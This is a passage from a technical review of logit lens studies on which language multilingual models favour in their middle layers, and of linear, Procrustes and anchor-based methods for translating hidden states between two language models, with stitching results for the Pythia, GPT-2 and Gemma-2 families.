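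Researchers can also add up the probability of all the words in a group, such as all English words. Each model can then keep its own vocabulary, provided that the tokens can be sorted into groups, which isn't always possible. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares English only with "non-English" because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. The studies below all compare models by word groups, usually languages, and none calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' layers.

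### English in the middle of Llama-2

About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model passes through English even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. They studied versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

In the main task, the prompt listed four words in German, French or Russian with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word without one. After the French word "fleur", for example, the correct next token was the Chinese character for "flower". In other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in a missing one. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of both the Chinese word and its English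 translation at every layer.

The translation and fill-in tasks gave the same pattern in all three Llama-2 models. Neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply and fell again as the Chinese word took over near the end. In the 70B model, the readings were almost uniform up to layer 40, with an entropy (how spread out a distribution is) of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, where the entropy was 1 to 2 bits, and Chinese dominated from layer 71 on. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, behaved like Llama-2.

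These results also show a problem with relative depth. In all three model sizes, the Chinese word's probability rose sharply over the last five layers. Five layers are about 16% of the 7B model but 6% of the 70B model, so matching layers by relative depth would pair the rise in one model with an earlier or later stage of the other. Counting layers back from the output would align the rise better.

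Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. They do not conclude that the model translates the prompt into English and then starts again. They measured how closely the 70B model's hidden states pointed along the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows resemble one another. This value stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so much of each middle state has little effect on the lens output.

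They avoided the tuned lens on purpose, because training it to match the Chinese output could remove the English signal they were looking for.

### How training data changes the readings

If the English phase comes from the training data, models trained on other language mixtures should show less of it. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three 13-billion-parameter models, Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. All three have 40 layers, so the researchers could compare them layer by layer without rescaling the depth. Swallow started from Llama-2's weights and was trained further, mostly on Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

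| Model | English / Japanese in training | Vocabulary | Middle layers on Japanese tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% / 0.1% | 32,000 | English |
| Swallow | 10% / 90% (further training only) | 43,176 | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% / 50% | 96,867 | Mostly Japanese |

The probabilities in LLM-jp's middle layers also depended on the language of the answer. Japanese was more probable than English when the answer was in Chinese, and less probable when it was in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models favour whichever of their main languages is closer to the target language.

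The models also differ in vocabulary. Many of the test words took several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each word. A word of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each therefore scores only 0.125, while a single-token word with the same probability per token scores 0.5. Wendler and colleagues had noticed that the English phase was weaker in languages where more of the words were single tokens. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of their Russian ones. Swallow's vocabulary has about 11,000 more tokens than Llama-2's, which could explain some of the difference between the two models.

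*OpenSeal* (2026), a project to build an open model for Southeast Asian languages, compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained on different multilingual data. On a Chinese fill-in task, English dominated around layer 24 in both. The model trained only on parallel data (matching texts in different languages) generally gave English a higher probability than the other model, especially at layers 30 and 31. Here too, the training mix seems to affect how strong the English phase is more than the order of events.

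### Aya-23 and Llama 3.1

Aya-23 is a family of models trained on a relatively balanced mixture of languages and tuned to follow instructions in 23 of them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai et al., 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1-8B, which learned mainly from English, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese. Each prompt gave five words with their translations and a sixth word for the model to translate. At every layer, the researchers added up the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages.

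On translations from English to Chinese, Aya-23's readings between layers 20 and 27 contained several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the most probable language in these layers. In Llama 3.1, English led until the final layers and few other languages appeared. Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2.

Trinley and colleagues report significant differences between Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 across 54 translation tasks for 8 of the 13 languages, although they name only seven of the eight. They take this as partial support for the idea that Aya-23 draws on related languages rather than English alone.

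The illustrated task is a weak test of that idea. English was the source language, so its high probability could come from the input rather than from an internal preference for it. Trinley and colleagues also acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese tokens probably still overlapped in their word lists, which could produce some of the Japanese signal. Their lens also omits the final normalization, so the length of a hidden state affects how sharply the probabilities peak, and therefore which words pass the study's threshold of 0.1. Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 use different kinds of normalization, so the omission may not affect them equally.

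The broader finding that Aya-23's readings are less English has better support. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) kept each model's own normalization and had Aya-23-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words, given in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu, into 36 languages. Of the correct answers that appeared in intermediate layers in a non-target language, 30.7% were in English for Aya-23 and 48.5% for Llama.

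*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found a similar difference in larger models writing whole sentences. Schut and colleagues counted how often the English equivalent of a generated word appeared in the intermediate readings. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. They point out that training data can't easily explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, which were well represented in both models' training. Model size may also play a part.

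Schut and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the English signal than Wendler and colleagues do. They added vectors to a model's hidden states to push its sentences towards a chosen topic, and vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the output language. They argue that both kinds should work about equally well if the concepts were neutral between languages.

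### Numbers, code, images and sound

The dominant language also appears in the lens readings when the input is not ordinary text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models map different kinds of input into a shared space, which the lens can partly read in the model's dominant language.

The first experiment used ordinary text, 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. English dominated the middle layers of Llama-2 and Llama-3 even on Chinese text. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese dominated the middle layers on English text.

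When Llama-3 was given a sum to complete, the lens showed about the same probability for the English word for the answer as for the numeral until around layer 25, after which the numeral was more probable. At commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers gave the word "and" a higher probability than the token that came next in the code. In LLaVA, which accepts images, the token closest to the hidden state of a plain coloured patch was the name of its colour in up to about 20% of cases. For SALMONN, which accepts sound, Wu and colleagues found that a recording's hidden states were more similar to those of its own label than to those of other labels.

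They also changed the states to check that the models use this content. In the sums, they added the difference between two English number words to the hidden state, for example to turn "three" into "two". In more than 90% of cases at the best setting, the models then wrote the smaller number and added "+1" to keep the sum correct.

### When the lens causes the difference

Logit lens readings of two models can differ because the models represent different things, or because the lens fits one model worse than the other at that layer. The lens was already known to work poorly on BLOOM, and Wu and colleagues' results show how this can make a comparison misleading. In BLOOM's middle layers, the lens showed no clear dominant language, and the top tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet in those same layers, the hidden states of an English sentence and its Chinese translation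 were more similar than those of unrelated sentences. A researcher who relied on the lens could wrongly conclude that BLOOM lacks the shared content found in Llama-3, because the lens doesn't decode that content into meaningful tokens.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested the problem by reading the same hidden states with the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model. The mixture model learns the region of hidden-state space that each language occupies and doesn't use the vocabulary. The test covered up to 12 models and 27 languages.

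On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods did. The gap between the logit lens and the mixture model was largest for models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still gave English high probability while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. For Apertus, which is more multilingual, the two methods were closer and both gave English little probability. The apparent difference between Llama-3.1 and Apertus therefore depends partly on the method.

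Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language independently. The tuned lens may push readings towards the final output, and the mixture model may confuse a language with its script. In a separate logit lens test on translation between non-English languages, the English signal was strongest in Llama-2-7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B. This order agrees with the earlier Aya-23 studies, but those also used the logit lens and could share its bias.

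Scores that summarize a reading can also relate to accuracy differently from one model to another. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) scores how abruptly the readings change when the top language switches between layers, on the theory that smoother readings should go with more accurate answers. On English questions about culture, with distracting English text added, higher scores went with lower accuracy in LLM-jp-3 (correlation −0.97) but with higher accuracy in Gemma 3 (0.98). Each correlation rests on only five points, and all five of Gemma 3's scores round to 0.02, so its correlation could come from tiny differences in the score.

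*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) checks lens readings against patching, an intervention that replaces a hidden state with one from another run. For prompts going from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the lens showed the total probability of English function words rising from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then falling to 3% by layer 33. Patching showed the change starting at about the same layer as the lens did. Running both tests on each model would make it easier to tell whether a difference between models is real or comes from a poorly fitting lens.

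Neither lens can show content that has no single-token name. Restricting the comparison to shared tokens excludes even more content, particularly in languages with little training data. Of 99 Estonian words that Wendler and colleagues tried, only one was a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary. A low divergence therefore does not prove that two models' hidden states contain the same information, because they could differ in everything the shared tokens can't express.

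Despite these limits, the own-lens comparison is the baseline for any translated reading, which uses a fitted map to convert one model's state into a form that another model's lens can decode. Fitting the map takes extra work and the map can introduce errors, so translation is worthwhile only if it recovers something the simpler method misses. BLOOM's middle layers would be a useful test case because BLOOM's own lens returns symbols there. Translation would improve on this if a model with a more readable lens produced sensible words from the translated states, and if changing the same content inside BLOOM altered its output as expected.

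## Fitting a translator between two models

A translator converts a hidden state from one layer of a source model into the coordinates of a chosen layer of a receiver model. To fit one, researchers run the same text through both models, pair the hidden states, and find the function that brings the source states as close as possible to their partners. They usually use linear maps, which multiply the state by a matrix, or affine maps, which also add a constant vector. A large neural network might fit better, but it could compute new content, which the receiver's lens would show as if it came from the source model. A simple map can succeed only if the two models arrange their states in similar ways.

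### Why a simple map might exist

The best-known argument that different models learn similar representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world behind them.

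To compare models with different coordinates, Huh and colleagues use the kernel, a table of the dot products between a model's vectors for every pair of inputs:

$$K(i,j)=f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j).$$

Rotating all of a model's vectors changes their coordinates but not these dot products. Conversely, if two models had identical kernels on a set of inputs, a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, would turn one model's vectors into the other's after the vectors with fewer coordinates were padded with zeros. Identical kernels would therefore guarantee a perfect translator for those inputs.

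The representations of real models agree only partly. Huh and colleagues measured this by listing each input's nearest neighbours in two models and counting how many the lists shared. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. The researchers also gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching images to vision models. In language models that predicted text better, each caption's neighbours more closely matched its image's neighbours in the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks, so capable models have fewer options. They also suggest that larger models are more likely to find the same one.

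Part of this trend may come from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider models produce more chance correlations. For unrelated vectors, the expected score under CKA (centered kernel alignment, which compares two whole kernels) grows roughly with the ratio of the width to the number of inputs. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. For two 32-layer models, that is the highest of 1,024 scores.

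To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one model's inputs, so that the captions no longer match their images, and recompute the score many times. Each time, they also repeat the search for the best pair of layers. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, $\tau$, becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. On 204 pairs of language and vision models, it lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which capable models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them.

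Shared neighbours do not guarantee a linear map. When a sheet of paper is rolled into a tube, points on it keep nearly all their neighbours, but no matrix can unroll it. A low CKA score doesn't rule out a linear map either. Stretching a model's space along one direction can lower the score, even though a matrix can reverse the stretch exactly. The experiments compared language models with models of images and video, using states averaged over the tokens of a caption. Two language models trained on similar text may agree more closely at single token positions.

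Other critics question what the agreement means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging towards. A translator can work without that consensus, because the two models need to agree with each other but not necessarily with reality.

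### What next-token training determines

A theorem gives a firmer reason to expect a linear map, although only at the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider two models that have the same width $d$ and give every possible next token the same probability after every text. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be their final normalized states after a text $x$, and let $u^A_w$ and $u^B_w$ be the rows of their unembedding matrices for token $w$. In the softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits. Equal probabilities therefore mean that, for any tokens $v$ and $w$,

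$$(u^A_v-u^A_w)\cdot h_A(x)=(u^B_v-u^B_w)\cdot h_B(x).$$

Now take $d$ such pairs of tokens and stack the differences as the rows of two square matrices, $D_A$ and $D_B$. The equations become $D_A h_A(x)=D_B h_B(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$h_B(x)=D_B^{-1}D_A\,h_A(x).$$

The matrix $D_B^{-1}D_A$ does not depend on the text, so a single linear map translates all the final states.

The theorem requires enough different tokens for the matrices to be invertible. The toy model with "Paris" and "London" fails this condition because it has only one pair of tokens, and a model of width 2 needs at least three tokens. The states (3, 1) and (5, 3) give the same probabilities, so a second model could place its states differently along the line through them without changing any prediction. Real vocabularies are far larger than the width of the model, but their vectors must also span the whole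 space.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) remove this condition and allow the two models to have different widths. They discard the parts of the final states that don't affect the differences between logits. The remaining parts have the same number of dimensions in both models and are related by an invertible linear map, while the discarded parts can differ in any way.

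*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about the data rather than a second model. It assumes that each input comes from a set of hidden factors, and that the factors of each class cluster around a central vector. Under these assumptions, a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss recovers the factors up to a linear map. If two classifiers recovered the same factors this way, a linear map would also connect their representations. The experiments used simulated data and images, so they offer only indirect support for language models.

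Each of these theorems covers the state that the model multiplies directly by its output matrix. A lens adds least at that layer, because the model's own output step already decodes it. Roeder and colleagues compared the last layer and three earlier ones across four sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more linearly related than the earlier ones, as the theorem suggests.

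For middle layers, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a weaker result. They compare models of the same design that have all reached the best possible loss and produce the same outputs. After a suitable rotation, reflection and shift, the states of two such models at a middle layer differ by at most

$$\epsilon=c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

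where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. The number $1+L$ limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances. If they preserve distances exactly, $L$ is 0 and the states match perfectly. But the bound grows quickly. At $L=0.01$ the square root is already about 0.14, and at $L=1$ it is about 1.73. A direction that the later layers ignore would break the condition entirely, because they would shrink distances along it to nothing. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test.

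Real models also never make exactly the same predictions. Nelson and colleagues cite Nielsen et al. (2025), who show that two models can be close in KL divergence while their last-layer representations remain far apart. The theorems make a linear map a sensible first choice, but whether it works at a middle layer has to be tested experimentally.

### Pairing the hidden states

Fitting is simplest when the two models share a tokenizer, because each position in a text then holds the same token in both. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked with such pairs from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They wanted to reuse a small model's sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many separate features, in a larger model. They recorded both models' states on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public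 collection of web pages. Each sample had up to 512 tokens for Pythia and GPT-2, and up to 128 for Gemma-2. They left out special tokens and kept another 1,000 samples for testing.

If the tokenizers differ, a researcher can match positions by where tokens end in the text. Suppose one model splits "autoregressive" into "aut", "ore" and "gressive", and the other splits it into "auto" and "regressive". The pieces end after 3, 6 and 14 characters in the first model and after 4 and 14 in the second. Only the final pieces end at the same character, so only their states are suitable to pair, because both models have processed exactly the same text by that point. Matching the starts of tokens would not ensure this.

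Matching endpoints leaves two problems. Most shared endpoints fall at the ends of words, so the translator sees few states from the middle of a word and may handle them badly. The models may also predict different next tokens. For example, just before "autoregressive", the first model should favour "aut" while the second should favour "auto". In late layers, where the states mostly describe the next token, the translator would also have to learn correspondences like this one.

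Averaging the states over a word or a whole text avoids the matching, and Gröger and colleagues did this for their captions. But a lens is applied to the state at one position, and an average over several positions may not resemble any state the model produces, so single positions are better for a translated reading.

The number of training pairs matters because the matrix is large. A map from Pythia-1B to Pythia-2.8B has 2,048 × 2,560 entries, or about 5.2 million. If the fit uses no more positions than the source model has dimensions, least squares can usually match every training pair exactly, even when the pairs are random. Large width inflates CKA for the same reason. Researchers should therefore test the map on new text and split the data by document, since neighbouring positions in a document have much in common.

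Chen and colleagues had far more data than this minimum, with up to 92 million positions for each Pythia and GPT-2 pair. Once they had stored the states for the Pythia pair, the fit still took only about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, less than 2% of what they needed to train one sparse autoencoder on the smaller model.

### Choosing the layers

The source layer is usually the one the researcher wants to study. The receiver layer is harder to choose, because two models may reach the same stage of processing at different depths.

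Chen and colleagues chose it with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method first reduces each model's states to the directions along which they vary most. It then finds the weighted sums of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other, and repeats this for further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations. Because the weights are free, SVCCA measures the strength of the linear relationship between the two models' states, which an affine translator relies on.

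CKA gives a different kind of score. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' states after subtracting the averages, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating or uniformly scaling either set of states leaves the score the same, but stretching one direction changes it. CKA is therefore better suited to choosing layers for a rotation than for a general affine map.

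Pairing layers by relative depth requires no calculation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) fitted linear maps from a shallower model's residual stream to a deeper model's and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They take this as a sign that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers.

The layers Chen and colleagues found with SVCCA only partly fit this rule. The table shows how many layers each model had completed at the matched points.

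| Source and receiver | Layers completed | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 3 of 6 and 4 of 12 | 50% and 33% |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 6 of 12 and 10 of 24 | 50% and 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 26 and 33 of 42 | 77% and 79% |

Choosing layers by relative depth would have given almost the same layer for Gemma, but layer 6 instead of 4 for Pythia and 12 instead of 10 for GPT-2. Neighbouring layers often have similar states, so the difference may matter little. Near the output, the Llama-2 readings suggest counting back from the last layer instead.

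A reasonable procedure would be to start at the same relative depth, fit maps to several nearby layers, and keep the map with the lowest error on new text. The lowest of many errors will look better than it should, for the reason Gröger and colleagues give. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of documents to choose the layer and another to measure the reported error.

### Least squares and ridge regression

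The remaining choice is the type of map. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the source and receiver states for pair $i$, after subtracting each model's average state. Least squares looks for the matrix $W$ that minimizes the total squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

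The solution is

$$W=C_{yx}\,(C_{xx}+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad C_{yx}=\sum_i y_i x_i^\top,\quad C_{xx}=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary least squares. To translate a new state, the researcher subtracts the source average, multiplies by $W$ and adds the receiver average, which makes the whole map affine.

Such a map can rotate the states and stretch or shrink each direction by a different amount, so it need not preserve angles or lengths. This flexibility lets it follow real differences between the models, but it also allows uneven shrinkage. When a source state predicts some part of the receiver state poorly, least squares moves its estimate of that part towards the average. If two coordinates have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the best slope is 0.5, and the translated values vary only half as much as the real ones. The normalization before the unembedding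 matrix can undo a uniform loss of length, but it can't restore a coordinate that has shrunk more than the others.

The squared error also gives most weight to coordinates with large variance, such as the extreme ones in Pythia-12B. A translator could achieve a low error by matching those coordinates and still lose a small difference that separates two tokens. Training the map on the receiver's next-token loss would address this. Chen and colleagues decided against it because it requires computing gradients through the models' remaining layers, and they found the squared error sufficient for their purpose.

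### Procrustes rotations

A Procrustes rotation allows no stretching. It minimizes the same squared error, but only over matrices $R$ that preserve lengths and angles, which means that $R^\top R=I$. Because $Rx_i$ is always as long as $x_i$, the only part of the error that depends on $R$ is the total dot product between the translated states and their partners. Minimizing the error therefore means making

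$$\sum_i y_i^\top Rx_i$$

as large as possible. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of $C_{yx}$, which writes the matrix as a rotation, a set of stretches $\Sigma$ and another rotation:

$$C_{yx}=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top.$$

The formula keeps the two rotations and drops the stretches. (Either "rotation" may include a reflection.)

The toy model and its rotated copy make a simple test. Leaving the averages aside, suppose the paired states are (1, 0) with (0, 1), and (0, 1) with (−1, 0). Then

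$$C_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is already a rotation by 90 degrees, so $R$ is the same matrix. It turns the state (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which is the correct state in the rotated copy.

If the receiver is wider, the researcher can pad the source states with zeros, which preserves every length and angle, but if it is narrower, the researcher has to drop some source dimensions. A single scaling factor can correct for a difference in overall magnitude between the two models' states. Its best value is the sum of the entries of $\Sigma$ divided by $\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2$.

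When two models have the same width, a rotation between them has about half as many free parameters as a general matrix, so it is less likely to fit noise. It is also easy to reverse, since its inverse is its transpose. But it can't correct uneven stretching between the models. The token vectors of the tied and untied OLMo-1B were still well short of a perfect match after the best rotation, so even closely related models probably differ by some uneven stretching or in some nonlinear way.

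### Paired affine maps

Chen and colleagues fitted two affine maps at once, $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model to the larger one and $T_\downarrow$ in the opposite direction. With $x$ and $y$ now standing for the unadjusted states of the smaller and larger model, the loss for each pair is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow x,\,y)+\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow y,\,x)\\&+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow x,\,x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow y,\,y),\end{aligned}$$

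where MSE is the squared error averaged over coordinates. The first two terms ask each map to produce the other model's real states. The last two penalize any change after a round trip, which pushes the maps to reverse each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. They trained the maps by gradient descent, and two passes over the data were enough.

A state of the smaller model can be mapped to the larger one and back without loss, but a state of the larger model has to pass through fewer dimensions, so its round trip can't always be exact. A map from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M goes from 512 dimensions to 768, so its outputs can vary along at most 512 of them. Chen and colleagues think this limit on the map's rank partly explains why sparse autoencoders worked less well after the transfer.

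Recovering a state after translating it to the other model and back is also weak evidence of a good translation. Any invertible map allows this, even one that sends source states to regions where the receiver's own states never occur. In the Gemma pair, sending a state from the smaller model to the larger one and back raised the next-token loss by less than 1%, but finishing the computation in the larger model raised that model's loss by 39%. Researchers should judge a translator mainly by the states it produces in the receiver.

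### Describing a state by its similarity to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map by changing how each model's states are described. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced them in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2023). The researcher picks a set of examples, called anchors, and runs them through both models. Each new state $h$ then becomes a list of its cosine similarities to the states of the $k$ anchors:

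$$r(h)=\big(\cos(h,a_1),\,\ldots,\,\cos(h,a_k)\big).$$

The list has $k$ numbers in both models, whatever their widths, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's space doesn't change it. In the toy model with anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 1) has similarities of about 0.95 and 0.32. In the rotated copy, the state is (−1, 3) and the anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so the similarities are the same.

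The method discards the length of each state, and it fails if one model stretches some directions more than others. It also needs anchors that cover the space well. If all of a model's states share a large common component, their cosine similarities will be close to 1, so subtracting the average state first should help.

A pretrained lens doesn't work on relative representations, because the unembedding matrix needs a hidden state in the receiver's coordinates. Moschella and colleagues instead trained the receiving part of a network on these representations from the start. Huh and colleagues describe how this approach could let an encoder trained in English work with a decoder trained in French.

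Maiorca (2026), in the thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, distinguishes methods that describe both models in such shared coordinates from methods that translate directly from one space to the other. Reversing the relative representation connects the two approaches. Let the rows of $A$ and $B$ be the anchor states in the source and receiver, each scaled to length 1. A source state $h$ of length 1 has the similarities $Ah$. The receiver vector that comes closest to having the same similarities is

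$$\hat h=B^{+}Ah,$$

where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$, the matrix that gives the least-squares solution. The result is again a linear map, but the anchors determine it instead of millions of training pairs. With fewer anchors than dimensions, its outputs can vary along at most $k$ directions. A researcher can also fit least squares or a Procrustes rotation to the anchor pairs, which is the approach of Maiorca and colleagues' *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023).

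| Method | Angles | Scale | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares or ridge | May change | May change differently in each direction | The smaller width |
| Procrustes rotation, equal widths | Preserved | Preserved, or changed by one factor | The full width |
| Paired affine maps | May change | May change differently in each direction | The smaller width |
| Reversed relative representation | Approximate, through the anchors | Lost | The number of anchors or the smaller width |

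### Nonlinear differences between models

Apart from shifting and rescaling the states, every fitted map in the table is a single matrix, and a matrix cannot capture some differences between models. Suppose the source model stores two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the receiver stores only their product $ab$. The product is uncorrelated with either feature alone, so the best linear prediction is always 0. A linear translator would therefore lose the product, even though the source state fully determines it.

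A small neural network could learn to multiply the features. LLaVA uses a two-layer network of this kind to convert visual features into inputs for a language model, which is sensible when the goal is good performance. For a lens reading, it would be misleading, because "ab" would appear in the translated state even though the source model had never computed the product. A linear map would omit "ab" instead. This error is easier to detect, because a linear map that loses information will also have a higher error on new text.

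### Translating without matched text

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) shows that translation is possible without paired examples. Its method, vec2vec, works on text embeddings, where an encoder model summarizes a whole text as one vector. It needs a collection of vectors from each encoder, but the two collections can come from different texts.

Small networks convert each encoder's vectors into a common space and from there into either encoder's coordinates. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Further penalties apply when a vector changes after a round trip or when translation changes the similarities between vectors.

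These extra conditions matter because matching the overall distribution does not ensure that each vector keeps its meaning. If the vectors for "Paris" and "London" formed two clusters of the same size and shape, a translator could swap them and still match the distribution. The round trip would not reveal the swap if the return map reversed it. Only the clusters' relations to the vectors for other texts could distinguish them.

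Jha and colleagues tested finished text embeddings, not the intermediate states of models that predict the next token. Those states may be harder to translate without paired data, since they depend on the current token and its position as well as on the meaning of the text. Unpaired translation is most useful when someone has the vectors but can't run the model that made them. A logit lens already requires access to a model's hidden states, and a researcher who can run both models can get matched pairs from any text, so there is little reason to use unpaired translation.

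## How much of a hidden state survives translation

A translator turns any source state into a vector of the right width, even if the result isn't useful in the receiver. Researchers check translated states in three main ways, and a translator can do well on one check and badly on another.

Explained variance compares translated states with the receiver's real states on new text. If $y_i$ is the real state for example $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the translated state and $\bar y$ is the average real state,

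$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect translator scores 1, and one that always returns the average state scores 0. A negative score means the average would have been a better guess than the translation.

Researchers measure receiver loss by stitching. The receiver finishes the computation from the translated state, and the loss reflects how well it predicts the next token. To test causal effect, they check whether a translated state or direction changes the receiver's output in the intended way, for example from one country's capital to another's.

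These measures detect different errors. Explained variance gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most, even if the receiver's later layers don't use them. Receiver loss depends only on what reaches the output, but it is averaged over all tokens, so a translator could lose rare facts and still score well. Causal tests check whether one piece of content survives, usually on a narrow task with few examples.

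### Stitching within a model family

Translation should be easiest between models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Chen and colleagues tested their paired affine maps by stitching in both directions. The table gives the average next-token loss in nats, and the percentages compare each stitched loss with the receiving model's own loss.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
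|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

A loss of 2.36 means that Gemma-2-9B typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9.4% (the geometric mean). When it starts from a translated state of the 2B model, the probability drops to 3.8%. In the other direction, the 2B model's probability drops from 8.0% to 6.5%.

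The percentages combine the effect of translation with the effect of starting from a smaller model, whose state may lack information that the larger model would have had at that point. In the GPT-2 pair, this missing information accounts for nearly all of the 11% increase. The stitched model's loss of 3.08 is almost the same as GPT-2 small's own loss of 3.07, so the translation loses little that the small model could use. In the Gemma pair, the stitched model's loss is 0.76 above the smaller model's own loss, so most of the increase must come from the translation or from how the larger model handles the translated state.

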